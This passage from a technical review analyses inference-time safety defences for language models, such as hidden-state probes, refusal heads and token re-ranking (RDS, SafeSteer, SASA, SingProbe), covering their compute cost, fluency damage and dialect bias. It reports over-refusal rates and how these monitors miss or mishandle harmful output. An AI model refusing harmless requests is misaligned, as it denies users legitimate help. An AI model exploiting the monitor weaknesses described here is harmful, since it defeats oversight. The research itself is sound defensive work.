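If a request is almost certainly harmful (0.95) but the model is unlikely to comply (0.1), the risk is 0.095 and the model refuses in its own words. If compliance is likely (0.8), the risk is 0.76 and the refusal head takes over. The method separates recognising a harmful request from predicting the model's behaviour, which the RDS probe combines. Han and colleagues report over 80% fewer harmful outputs on safety benchmarks. In their formula, the risk depends only on the prompt, so as written the method would not detect an answer that turns harmful later, although they describe the probes as monitoring the whole response.

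SafeNudge (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) uses a classifier to detect a jailbreak in progress, then inserts a short text into the response that points the model towards a safe answer. The model continues from there, with its weights unchanged. This reduced successful jailbreaks by about 30%, much less than stopping generation does, because the model can still produce a harmful answer after the inserted text.

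SingProbe-Med, a medical version of SingProbe, replaces tokens, but only for a while. It watches a 100-billion-parameter medical model and steps in only where the text makes a claim that matters clinically. It then needs either a high overall risk, or a moderate one together with a sign that an error is about to appear within 32 tokens or has just appeared. From that point on, a copy of the model fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice runs alongside it, and the system chooses among the original model's top $k$ tokens using the logits

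$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{model}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{risky}}$$

Suppose the model gives one token a logit of 4 and another a logit of 3, and the risky copy gives them 5 and 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the new logits are 2 and 5, so the second token becomes more likely than the first.

With no time limit, this made 25% of the model's wrong answers no longer clearly wrong, and half of those became clearly safe. It also made 1.8% of the safe answers worse. A version limited to 64 tokens improved 24% of the wrong answers and made 2.5% of the safe ones worse. The SingProbe team concludes that most of the useful corrections happen soon after the alarm. That is plausible, but the limited version also used a larger $\alpha$ and a larger $k$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

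In the same results, when the system intervened, it improved 30% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6.8% of the safe ones. Assuming that answers without an intervention stayed the same, it must have intervened in about 83% of the wrong answers and 27% of the safe ones. The interventions in safe answers were false alarms, but they did little damage. The system had more trouble correcting wrong answers than detecting them, since about 70% of the wrong answers it acted on remained wrong.

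What the user gets in each case differs considerably.

| Response to an alarm | If the alarm is correct | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | The text so far, then a stock refusal | The same, and the rest of a good answer is lost |
| Refusal head | A refusal that gives reasons | A refusal with reasons that don't apply |
| Inserted text | An answer that may change course | An answer that may change course for no reason |
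| Replaced tokens | A complete answer, possibly still harmful | A complete answer, usually still good |

### The same alarms with a different response

No study has compared stopping and steering with the same probe and the same alarms, but the results of value-filtered decoding allow a rough estimate. At its strictest setting on HH-RLHF, the filter caught most unsafe answers but usually replaced them with other unsafe ones. If each alarm had triggered a fixed refusal instead, about 97 of 100 answers would have been safe, and about four good answers would have been replaced. With steering, Einbinder and colleagues reached 96 safe answers out of 100 only at a setting where the filter changed 69 of them.

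Stopping does well here because about three quarters of the alarms were correct. With an early warning like SingProbe's, stopping the answers whose openings score highest would throw away 57 harmless answers for every 43 harmful ones it prevents. Replacing tokens would prevent fewer of the 43 harmful answers, but would leave most of the 57 harmless ones usable.

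## What the probe costs in speed and memory

A probe uses very little compute to score a hidden state. Computing a new hidden state for every candidate token uses far more, so steering takes more compute than monitoring.

SafeSteer's probe needs far less computation than the model that produces the hidden states. In a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, projecting one state onto four components takes 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 multiplications, and computing the score takes four more. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 7 billion multiplications per token, roughly one per parameter. For ten candidates, computing the hidden states with the full model takes about 70 billion multiplications, and scoring them takes about 164,000.

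Even larger probes are small compared with the language model. The three-layer network that Einbinder and colleagues use for value-filtered decoding has about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model. SingProbe's network for Llama-3.1-8B has 8.1 million, or 0.1% of that model's weights.

### Monitoring without look-ahead

The *SingProbe Technical Report* has the most careful measurements of the overhead from a probe that only reads and does not steer. The team served Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, with and without a probe of 5.2 million parameters. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The probe lengthened the time between tokens by 0.18% when the server handled one request at a time and by 0.45% when it handled 32. The overhead rose slightly with load, though the team describes it as stable, and even the highest figure is far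 too small for a user to notice.

To judge the prompt before the response starts, a system would also need to run the probe during prefill. This delayed the first token by roughly 1% to 2%, but the estimate is rough because at some loads the delay varied by several percentage points between rounds. The relative overhead may also be higher for small models. For example, the probe for Qwen3-0.6B is 0.4% of the size of its model, compared with 0.004% for Ling-3.0-flash.

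In SingProbe-Med, an intervention can take much more time and memory than the monitoring that triggers it, because each intervention runs a second, fine-tuned copy of the medical model.

| Configuration | Average time per request |
|---|---|
| Medical model alone | 37.3 s |
| With monitoring (estimate) | 37.4 s |
| With the second copy running throughout | 60.9 s |
| With the second copy running for 64 tokens (estimate) | 39.2 s |

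Running the second copy throughout makes a request take 63% longer, and limiting it to 64 tokens reduces that to about 5%. The monitoring figures imply responses of about 3,000 tokens, so the second copy adds about 8 milliseconds for each token it runs on when it runs throughout, but about 29 when it runs for only 64 tokens. One likely reason for the longer delay per token is that the second copy has its own key-value cache and has to process the existing text before it can contribute.

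### Ten candidates in one batch

Look-ahead with ten candidates per token multiplies the arithmetic by ten, but it need not make generation ten times slower. A GPU generating a single response spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. An Nvidia A800, the GPU on which Zeng and colleagues ran SafeSteer, can read about 2 terabytes per second and perform about 300 trillion arithmetic operations per second. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight occupies 14 gigabytes, which takes about 7 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

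If all ten candidates go through the model in one batch, the GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to all ten. The arithmetic for all ten takes about half a millisecond, well within the 7 milliseconds needed to read the weights. Ten separate passes would take 70 milliseconds.

A busy server already uses this spare capacity by batching many users' requests, so look-ahead competes with other users' responses for it. The following estimates assume that the GPU reaches its peak speeds and ignore the time to read the key-value cache.

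| Responses in progress | Time per token, no look-ahead | Time per token, ten candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| 15 | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| 150 | 7 ms | 70 ms |

A test on an otherwise idle GPU can therefore make look-ahead seem to cause almost no slowdown, even if the same method would cut a busy server's output by 90%. The published figures for RDS, SafeSteer and SASA do not show how their speed changes with load, so they are of little use for estimating the computing resources needed to run these methods for many users.

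### RDS with and without its draft head

Of the four main designs, only RDS has a test that separates the look-ahead's effect on speed from the draft head's. Zeng and colleagues measured tokens per second with no defence, with RDS, and with a version of RDS in which the full model computes every look-ahead.

| Model | No defence | RDS, full look-ahead | RDS with draft head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 41.68 | 21.25 | 73.17 |
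| Vicuna-13B | 31.74 | 16.85 | 78.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.30 | 21.04 | 97.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.77 | 22.25 | 69.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 34.61 | 20.39 | 73.46 |

Without the draft head, RDS is 41% to 50% slower than the undefended model, which is the clearest available measurement of how much look-ahead slows generation when it runs at every token. Two passes per token, one for the batch of candidates and another for the chosen token, should halve the speed. An efficient implementation would avoid the second pass by keeping the winning candidate's look-ahead state, which is the same state the model needs to predict the next token.

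With the draft head, RDS runs at 1.76 to 2.47 times the speed of the undefended model. Zeng and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.12 to 3.09 times over the baselines, but the lower figure is for RDS against no defence on Qwen2, and the higher is for RDS against SafeDecoding on Vicuna-13B. The full published results range from 1.67 times the speed of DRO, a competing defence, on Vicuna-7B to 3.89 times the speed of Self-Examination on Llama 2.

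None of these comparisons shows that the probe is free, because only RDS has a draft head. A draft head speeds up generation without any probe, as in EAGLE's original use, known as speculative decoding. Checking several drafted tokens takes the full model little longer than a pass for one token, because the GPU still reads the weights only once. If the head proposes four tokens and the full model accepts each with probability 0.75, stopping at the first rejection, one pass produces on average

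$$1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4 \approx 3.05$$

tokens. The leading 1 is the token that the full model supplies itself. After subtracting the time for drafting, an undefended model with a draft head could plausibly match or exceed the speed of RDS. Testing that model would have shown the cost of the probe, but the comparison is missing from the paper.

The paper leaves unclear whether the full model checks the draft, but the size of the speed-up may also suggest that it does. The draft head is about a thirtieth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, so one might expect much more than a doubling in speed if it wrote the whole response alone. A doubling is closer to what ordinary speculative decoding achieves. But slow software could also explain the modest gain. Undefended Vicuna-7B took 24 milliseconds per token, more than three times as long as an A800 needs to read the weights,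 so something other than the model's size may have limited the speed.

Small differences in these measurements probably mean little. Self-Reminder only adds text to the prompt, yet Qwen2 ran 18% faster with it than without any defence. Vicuna-13B was also faster under RDS than the smaller Vicuna-7B.

### SafeSteer's five percent

SafeSteer has no draft head, and its reported slowdown is small. On Qwen2.5-VL, speed fell 5%, from 97.89 to 92.97 tokens per second. The three competing defences ran at 29 to 59 tokens per second. Fitting the probe took 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes. MLLM-Protector, which trains a separate harm detector and a second model to rewrite harmful answers, needed 15 hours.

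The 5% is hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not report how many tokens SafeSteer steered in the speed test, or how many candidates it considered for each. In their other tests, it steered at most 20 tokens. If a steered token takes two passes, as the RDS results suggest, and each response reaches the 128-token limit, the expected speeds are as follows.

| Steered tokens | Expected tokens per second |
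|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2 |
| 10 | 90.8 |
| 20 | 84.7 |
| All 128 | 48.9 |

The reported speed would fit a system that steers only about the first seven tokens, or one that steers every token but reuses the winning candidate's state and computes the look-aheads in an efficient batch. In the first case, SafeSteer would be fast because it stops looking ahead early, and protection throughout a long response would slow generation much more. The published figure therefore does not establish that continuous steering slows generation by 5%.

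### SASA's running time and memory

SASA looks ahead at every token of its 20-token continuations. To limit computation, it evaluates only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the total probability. Ko and colleagues compared it with plain generation and with RAD.

| | Plain | SASA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, time | 2.1 h | 2.9 h | 5.5 h |
| GPT2-Large, memory | 3.1 GB | 3.8 GB | 4.3 GB |
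| Llama-2-7B, time | 2.9 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 h |
| Llama-2-7B, memory | 15.5 GB | 17.3 GB | 16.7 GB |

SASA adds 38% to the running time of GPT2-Large but only 7% to that of Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B has about nine times as many parameters as GPT2-Large, yet plain generation took only 1.4 times as long, so much of the time in both tests was probably fixed overhead rather than time spent running the model. This overhead lowers both percentages, so the smaller figure for Llama-2-7B does not necessarily mean that look-ahead adds proportionally less time as models grow.

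Ko and colleagues also caution that they did not optimise any of the methods. They did not reuse earlier computations, although RAD's reward model was designed to allow this, so better software could shrink RAD's disadvantage considerably. They suggest that SASA could also save time by intervening only once every few tokens, but this would weaken detoxification.

SASA uses more memory than RAD on Llama-2-7B, even though RAD loads a second model. The probe's weights take up only a few tens of kilobytes, so nearly all of the extra 1.8 gigabytes must come from processing the candidates.

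How much memory the candidates need depends on how the software handles the key-value cache. For Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB}$$

per token. The first factor of 2 is for the key and the value. Ten candidates that share the cache of the preceding text add only about 5 megabytes. If the software instead makes ten copies of the cache for a 1,000-token text, they take up about 5 gigabytes.

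### Looking ahead only after a rejection

The selection rule determines how many look-aheads a method needs. RDS picks the candidate with the highest score, so it must score all of them, and SafeSteer and SASA need every score to compute their probabilities. Value-filtered decoding scores one candidate and draws the other 39 only if the probe rejects it.

If the probe accepts the first token drawn, the look-ahead need not add a forward pass. The model must process that token anyway to predict the next one, and the same pass produces the hidden state for the probe. The user sees each token one step later. For a 300-token response with five rejections, the model computes 300 states for the first draws and 5 × 39 = 195 for the replacement candidates. Scoring 40 candidates at every token would require 12,000 states.

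By this count, the filter should need much less computation than controlled decoding, which evaluates 40 sampled tokens at every step. Einbinder and colleagues describe the filter's computational efficiency as comparable to that of the methods they tested it against. Both can be true if the GPU had spare capacity, because a batch of 40 then takes little longer than a single token. The reduction in computation would matter more on a busy server and would be smaller at strict thresholds, which cause more rejections.

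Training the probe takes more resources than running it. Training used 80,000 or 120,000 judged answers per dataset, and calibrating the threshold took another 1,000 examples. Einbinder and colleagues used eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and generation. SafeSteer's probe needs the hidden states of only 400 prompts and no generated answers.

### What an operator needs

All these methods need access to the model's hidden states, which in practice means running the model oneself. Customers of a service that returns only text cannot add such a probe, though the provider could.

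Each model also needs its own probe. The SingProbe team released 29 probes, each for one model, including separate ones for the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Those three probes are the same size but not interchangeable, because retraining a model can change what a given direction in its hidden states represents. Even a modest update to a model is therefore a reason to test its probe again.

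| Method | Data for the probe | States to compute per token | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe (monitoring) | Labelled prompts and responses | None beyond the model's own | Serving software that passes hidden states to the probe |
| RDS | 200 prompts | One per candidate, from the draft head | A draft head trained for the model |
| SafeSteer | 400 prompts | One per candidate at each steered token | A steering vector for image attacks |
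| SASA | 2 million comments | One per candidate | None |
| Value-filtered decoding | 80,000 or 120,000 judged answers | One, or 40 after a rejection | A calibrated threshold |

Adapting the serving software often takes more work than building the probe. Operators commonly run models with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which batch requests and manage the key-value cache. For monitoring, the program has to pass selected hidden states to a small network. The SingProbe team published modified versions of both that do this. Look-ahead requires deeper changes, because the program must branch the cache for each candidate, keep the chosen candidate's branch and free the memory used by the others while serving other users. Einbinder and colleagues have released a version of their method for vLLM.

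## Effects on fluency, helpfulness and harmless requests

Papers on steering methods often sum up the damage to ordinary answers as a loss of "utility", a word that covers four things. Fluency in the narrow sense means that each sentence is grammatical, and coherence means that the sentences fit together. An answer is helpful if it does what the user asked. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. A method can do worse on any one of these without doing worse on the others.

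Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, that is, how to stop a program. Each answer below fails in a different way, and two automatic measures that take little compute detect only some of the failures.

| Answer | Problem | Perplexity | Search for refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Process the kill number use with." | Grammar | High | No match |
| "First look up the process number. Pythons need a warm enclosure." | Coherence | Somewhat raised | No match |
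| "There are several ways to stop a process." | Helpfulness | Low | No match |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing." | Over-refusal | Low | Match |

### What the usual measures miss

Perplexity depends on the probabilities $p_i$ that a scoring model gives to the $n$ tokens of a text:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p_i\Bigr)$$

A text in which every token had a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4. Garbled grammar raises perplexity, but stock refusals and repetitive sentences are highly predictable, so they score well. Yang, Yi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between perplexity and human ratings of individual sentences, so perplexity accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings (*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, 2022).

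The same paper shows that two ways of using perplexity can give opposite results. Its method, UDDIA, steers GPT-2 away from toxic and biased text. At one setting, text generated with UDDIA had a perplexity of 22.6, slightly better than plain GPT-2's 25.5. But when Yang and colleagues measured how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 1,580, against 23 for plain GPT-2. The steered model wrote predictable text while giving very low probabilities to much of what people write. The second test exaggerates the damage, because the researchers switched off the part of UDDIA that protects fluency. Pure re-ranking would do even worse on this test, because it gives a probability of zero to every token outside the top $k$, and a single such token in an article would make the perplexity infinite.

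Judge scores, in which a strong language model rates each answer, can detect incoherence and unhelpfulness, but papers often average several ratings, which can hide a failure. In the RDS experiments, a competing defence called Self-Examination made Llama 2 refuse every harmless request in both refusal tests. GPT-4 rated the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions 1.35 out of 5 for helpfulness but 3.53 for clarity, presumably because a refusal is easy to understand.

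The method of Einbinder and colleagues did best on similarity to the unmodified answer. This metric measures how much a method changed the answer, but not whether the changes mattered. Adding "not" to an instruction about a medicine can reverse its meaning while leaving nearly every word the same. A completely reworded answer can also be as good as the original.

The easiest way to test for over-refusal is to search for refusal phrases, but this produces both false positives and false negatives. It counts "I'm sorry to hear about your dog. Here is what to do" as a refusal, and misses an answer that lectures the user and changes the subject without a stock phrase. False negatives matter more for probes, which can redirect an answer mid-sentence.

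### Plausible tokens, implausible text

The top-$k$ restriction ensures only that ordinary sampling could have picked each token, so the finished text could still be extremely unlikely. Xu and colleagues nevertheless called the restriction "a guarantee for generation quality" in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, and Zeng and colleagues later wrote in the SafeSteer paper that it "ensures the semantic fluency of the generation".

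Suppose the ten candidates at every step have probabilities of 60%, 15%, 8%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Ordinary sampling from these candidates produces text with a perplexity of about 4, as measured by the model itself. If the probe scores all ten about equally, SafeSteer draws each about 10% of the time, and the perplexity rises to about 25 even though every token still comes from the top ten.

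A fixed $k$ causes the most trouble when only one continuation is correct. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 98%. A list of five would still include four other tokens, and if all five had equal scores, SafeSteer would choose "Paris" only 20% of the time. An answer such as "The capital of France is Lyon" would be fluent but wrong. SASA avoids this because its candidate list has no fixed length. If the list stops at 90% of the total probability, it contains only "Paris".

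One sample output in *Leashing the Inner Demons* reads in full: "This week has reminded white folks everywhere." Each word follows naturally from the one before, but the sentence omits what the week reminded them of. The paper's only measure of quality was diversity, based on the share of distinct words and word pairs. At $k = 10$, re-ranking raised diversity on story prompts from 54 to 83. That is weak evidence of quality, since a random list of words would also score very well. Xu and colleagues did not use human ratings because they wanted to avoid exposing people to highly toxic text.

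The RDS answer about stealing a car has a similar fault on a larger scale. Its opening, "The best way of stealing a car is", leads the reader to expect a method. The continuation, "not advisable", is grammatical, but it applies to the best way of stealing a car when it should apply to the theft itself. The probe can only choose the next token, so it cannot revise an opening that no longer fits.

A few sentences later, the answer recommends "alternative ways to access a car without permission", and then lists borrowing, renting and public transport. Taken literally, the phrase describes the crime that the answer has just warned against. The model could have made this error by choosing one plausible token at a time. After "access a car", the word "without" could have led to "without breaking the law", and "permission" is a common word after "without".

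The probe may not be responsible for all of this. With a safety prompt and no probe, the model began its answer with the same words and advised stealing the car "by using your own car". It evidently wrote nonsense about this question even without the probe. Zeng and colleagues do not show the model's answer without any defense, which would be the fairest comparison.

The RDS answer would pass most automatic tests. A safety classifier would probably label it safe, its perplexity is unlikely to stand out, and it contains neither "I'm sorry" nor "As an AI". Only a person or a judge model checking whether its sentences are consistent would detect the problem.

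### Helpfulness and refusals under RDS

To test helpfulness, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to Just-Eval, a set of general instructions, on five scales from 1 to 5.

| | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B with RDS | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.55 | 4.41 | 4.59 | 4.24 |
| Clarity | 4.87 | 4.78 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Factuality | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.42 | 4.30 |
| Depth | 4.28 | 4.16 | 4.51 | 4.16 |
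| Engagement | 4.29 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 4.57 |
| Average | 4.49 | 4.38 | 4.63 | 4.42 |

All ten ratings fell, by an average of 0.11 points for Vicuna-13B and 0.21 for Llama 2. Llama 2 lost 0.35 in both helpfulness and depth. Clarity and engagement fell less, so the average understates the loss on the scales that matter most to a user. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, but a drop on every scale for both models is unlikely to be pure noise.

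The RDS paper describes utility under RDS as "largely unaffected" and reports that the other defences did more damage. Most did, but SafeDecoding lost only 0.04 points on Llama 2, and Self-Examination lost nothing on Vicuna-13B. RDS came second among the four defences on both models, which makes it the most consistent of them. The paper has no Just-Eval results for the version of RDS that computes look-aheads with the full model, so RDS's loss could come from the probe's choices, errors in the draft head, or both.

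For over-refusal, the main test was XSTest. The table shows the share of its harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No defence | RDS | RDS, full look-ahead | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Vicuna-13B | 20% | 12% | 22% | 72% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 12% | 15% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 64% | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 64% |

The 35 published XSTest results for RDS, the undefended models and the five competing defences are all multiples of 4%. This can hardly be a coincidence, and it suggests that the test used about 25 prompts, although XSTest has 250 harmless ones. If so, the improvement from 4% to 0% on Vicuna-7B is a difference of one prompt, and the improvement on Vicuna-13B is a difference of two. Even a model that refuses 11% of such prompts on average would refuse none of the 25 about one time in twenty. Some of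 the figures for full look-ahead are not multiples of 4%, so they may come from a different number of prompts.

Drawing five answers per prompt may favour RDS here, as it may in the tests on harmful requests. If one refusal in five is enough to count a prompt as refused, a prompt that the undefended model refuses 20% of the time counts as refused 67% of the time, while RDS as printed has only one chance to refuse. Vicuna-13B's drop from 20% to 12% could come entirely from this difference.

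Neither problem can explain the gap between RDS and SafeDecoding, which is at least 32 percentage points on every model. (The paper understates the gap for Vicuna-7B by printing SafeDecoding's average refusal rate as 24%, when the two test results average 34%.) String matching could explain part of the gap. It easily finds the stock refusals that SafeDecoding promotes, but RDS can steer an answer away from the question in less familiar words. If RDS had deflected a harmless question the way it deflected the car theft request, string matching might have counted the result as an answer.

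An answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. The RDS answer about stealing a car in *Grand Theft Auto 4* recommended ramming the car with another vehicle, but a player only has to walk up to a car and press a button.

Zeng and colleagues mention that re-ranking still produces a refusal if every candidate leads to one, which is consistent with Llama 2's refusal rate staying at 64%. A probe of this kind can avoid adding to a model's over-refusal but can do little to reduce it. The refusal rates also don't correspond to how well the probe distinguishes harmful from harmless XSTest prompts. Its AUC was only 0.71 on Vicuna-7B, which refused nothing under RDS, and 0.83 on Vicuna-13B, which refused 12%. This would be expected if the probe's recognition of the request cancels out when the method compares candidates.

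### SafeSteer's gains and losses

Zeng and colleagues tested SafeSteer's helpfulness on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images that require skills such as reading text, spatial awareness and arithmetic. GPT-4 scored the answers. They measured over-refusal by searching for phrases like "I'm sorry" in answers to harmless instructions about harmless images from VLGuard.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
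|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet score, no defence | 31.0 | 57.5 | 46.6 |
| MM-Vet score, SafeSteer | 27.6 | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| VLGuard refusals, no defence | 15.8% | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| VLGuard refusals, SafeSteer | 14.0% | 15.4% | 11.3% |

With SafeSteer, the MM-Vet scores of two models fell by about a tenth (3.4 and 5.3 points), and the third model's score rose by a fifth (9.4 points). Chance could account for some of this, because MM-Vet has only 218 questions and SafeSteer sampled its answers at a temperature of 1. If each answer were simply right or wrong and the runs were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by four or five points. The losses are about that size, but the gain is about twice as large, so chance alone is a less convincing explanation for it.

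The limit of 128 tokens per answer may explain more. With no defence, Qwen3-VL scored 11 points below Qwen2.5-VL, although it is the newer model. If Qwen3-VL explains its reasoning before answering, the limit would cut off many correct answers. A method that shortened its answers would then raise its score without making it better at the task. SafeSteer does make the answer more concise in one of the paper's examples. Repeating the experiment with a longer limit would be an easy way to test this explanation.

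The gain is also not specific to the probe, since MRD, a defence that adds observations about possible risks to the prompt, raised Qwen3-VL's score to 53.3. Another possible explanation is that SafeSteer reduced refusals of MM-Vet questions, since Qwen3-VL also had the largest drop in refusals on VLGuard.

MRD preserved more of the other two models' scores than SafeSteer did, with 30.3 for LLaVA-1.5 and 55.8 for Qwen2.5-VL. But it gave little protection, and on Qwen2.5-VL the FigStep attack succeeded more often with MRD than with no defence. SafeSteer's losses are easier to accept on Qwen2.5-VL, where its safety results were much better, than on LLaVA-1.5, where ECSO scored slightly higher on MM-Vet and was safer on MM-SafetyBench.

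SafeSteer was tested on MM-Vet, the same benchmark that supplied the 200 harmless examples used to train its probe. The probe never saw the correct answers, but it learned to classify these questions as harmless, so SafeSteer would rarely apply its steering vector to them. The test therefore gives little evidence of how SafeSteer handles harmless questions that the probe misclassifies as harmful, where the vector could do the most damage.

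The refusal results are statistically stronger. The percentages are consistent with a test of 558 prompts, on which SafeSteer reduced refusals by 10 for LLaVA-1.5, 33 for Qwen2.5-VL and 61 for Qwen3-VL. The last two reductions are too large to be chance, but they are puzzling because SafeSteer's rule is supposed to favour refusals.

String matching could explain the drop in refusals. After "I'm", a model about to refuse might produce "sorry" 95% of the time. If SafeSteer samples almost evenly from five candidates, it will produce "sorry" only about 20% of the time and otherwise continue with words such as "unable" or "afraid". The user still gets a refusal, but a search for "I'm sorry" finds far fewer. A judge model or a human reader could determine whether the refusals disappeared or were only reworded.

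### Correcting a token or redoing the passage

RDS and SafeSteer do not revise a token once they have chosen it. Yang and colleagues compared this kind of correction with one that can restart the whole passage. UDDIA uses a toxicity classifier on GPT-2's hidden states to adjust only the bias terms in the model's upper layers during generation, rather than re-ranking tokens.

The token-level version adjusted the model only at tokens where the classifier's toxicity estimate exceeded a threshold, and repeated the adjustment there. The redo version adjusted the model at every token. If the finished passage had a perplexity above 30, the system rewrote it with fewer layers adjusted. The researchers tested both versions on 1,000 prompts with five continuations each, along with a third version that adjusted the model at every token but never rewrote a passage.

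| Version | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level, only after an alarm | 14.3% | 37.6 |
| Every token, no redo | 4.0% | 47.1 |
| Every token, with redo | 4.3% | 22.4 |

The redo version had lower toxicity and better fluency than the token-level one. Yang and colleagues suggest that toxicity often spans many tokens, and that an imperfect classifier makes a threshold unreliable. The version in the middle row adjusts every token without redoing anything, and its toxicity was just as low, so the lower toxicity comes from adjusting every token and the better fluency from redoing the passage. Part of the fluency gain is built in, because the method rejects passages with high perplexity and the researchers used perplexity to measure fluency.

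For probes, this suggests that checking each finished sentence or paragraph for fluency, and redoing it if it fails, could repair damage that isn't visible in any single token. A better check would also look for contradictions, since the car-theft answer might have passed a perplexity test. Redoing text takes time (up to twice as long per token for UDDIA), and a chatbot that streams its output would have to hold back each passage until it passed the check.

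### Dialects and mentions of minorities

An average can also hide damage that falls mainly on some users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including PPLM and GeDi, and measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 for tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

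Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between African-American English and White-Aligned English. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare continuations from the steered models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The steered models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. Crowdworkers judging which continuation stayed on topic preferred GeDi's half as often for these prompts as for the others.

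The researchers trace the problem to the training labels. People who do not know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns to steer text away from the dialect and from mentions of minorities, as well as from abuse. SASA's probe was also trained on human ratings of online comments, so it could have the same bias.

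In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found a similar pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. People rated text from detoxified versions of the model for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt, and none of these ratings differed from the original model's by more than 4%. But removing toxic documents from the training data made the model worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups, and the ratings did not reflect this.

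Welbl and colleagues also prove that perplexity can hide very strong bias in a filter. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. It can then reduce the probability of any text by a factor of at most $1/\epsilon$. Spread over $n$ tokens, the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by at most

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about female actors would leave the model writing almost nothing about them, but it would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046, which is an increase in perplexity of less than 5%. A small rise in perplexity is therefore not evidence that a filter is unbiased, though a large rise is evidence of bias. The proof concerns filters that accept or reject whole texts, but the researchers expect similar problems with other methods.

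Toxicity scores can overstate how toxic a text is. In the most strongly filtered version of the DeepMind model, 30% of the continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters found that most texts still scored as likely toxic after strong detoxification were not toxic. Lowering the scores further would therefore mainly suppress harmless text.

*Leashing the Inner Demons* provides the closest evidence on re-ranking. It measured how often the generated text mentioned minority groups. Re-ranking cut this rate by about half on both toxic prompts (from 0.151% to 0.082%) and story prompts. However, 0.151% of 5,000 texts is only about eight, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its direction agrees with the larger studies.

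In a later check, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-2 about 2,000 pairs of prompts, one in standard American English and the other in African-American English. UDDIA reduced the perplexity of the continuations from 26.6 to 22.6 for standard English and from 60.2 to 28.2 for African-American English, which nearly closed the gap. DExperts raised both figures and widened the gap. UDDIA's lower perplexity on the African-American English prompts could mean that the model became better at the dialect, or that it switched to standard English, which the scoring model predicts more easily. Human ratings of style, like those in the 2021 study, could distinguish between these explanations.

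### Tests that are still missing

The RDS and SafeSteer papers don't test dialect or some other kinds of text on which re-ranking could do more damage than it did on short general answers. The tests of SafeSteer and SASA used short texts, and longer texts are more likely to drift. If steering spoiled one token in 10,000, a 100-token answer would be undamaged 99% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would be undamaged only 37% of the time.

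Substitutions are also more likely to cause errors in reasoning and code than in conversation. Replacing "big" with "large" does a paragraph no harm, but a wrong variable name can stop a program from running. Just-Eval and MM-Vet cover a range of skills, but the papers report no separate results for code or multi-step reasoning. Tests of these skills would be easier to score than the existing ones, because a researcher could run the programs and check the final answers to mathematical problems without relying on perplexity or a judge model.

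The dialect studies all used English, and neither the RDS nor the SafeSteer paper reports results in any other language. A probe fitted on English requests might rank candidates differently in Hindi or Arabic, where the model may also have fewer good continuations among its top $k$. Researchers would also have to count refusals differently, since searching for "I'm sorry" would miss refusals written in Chinese.
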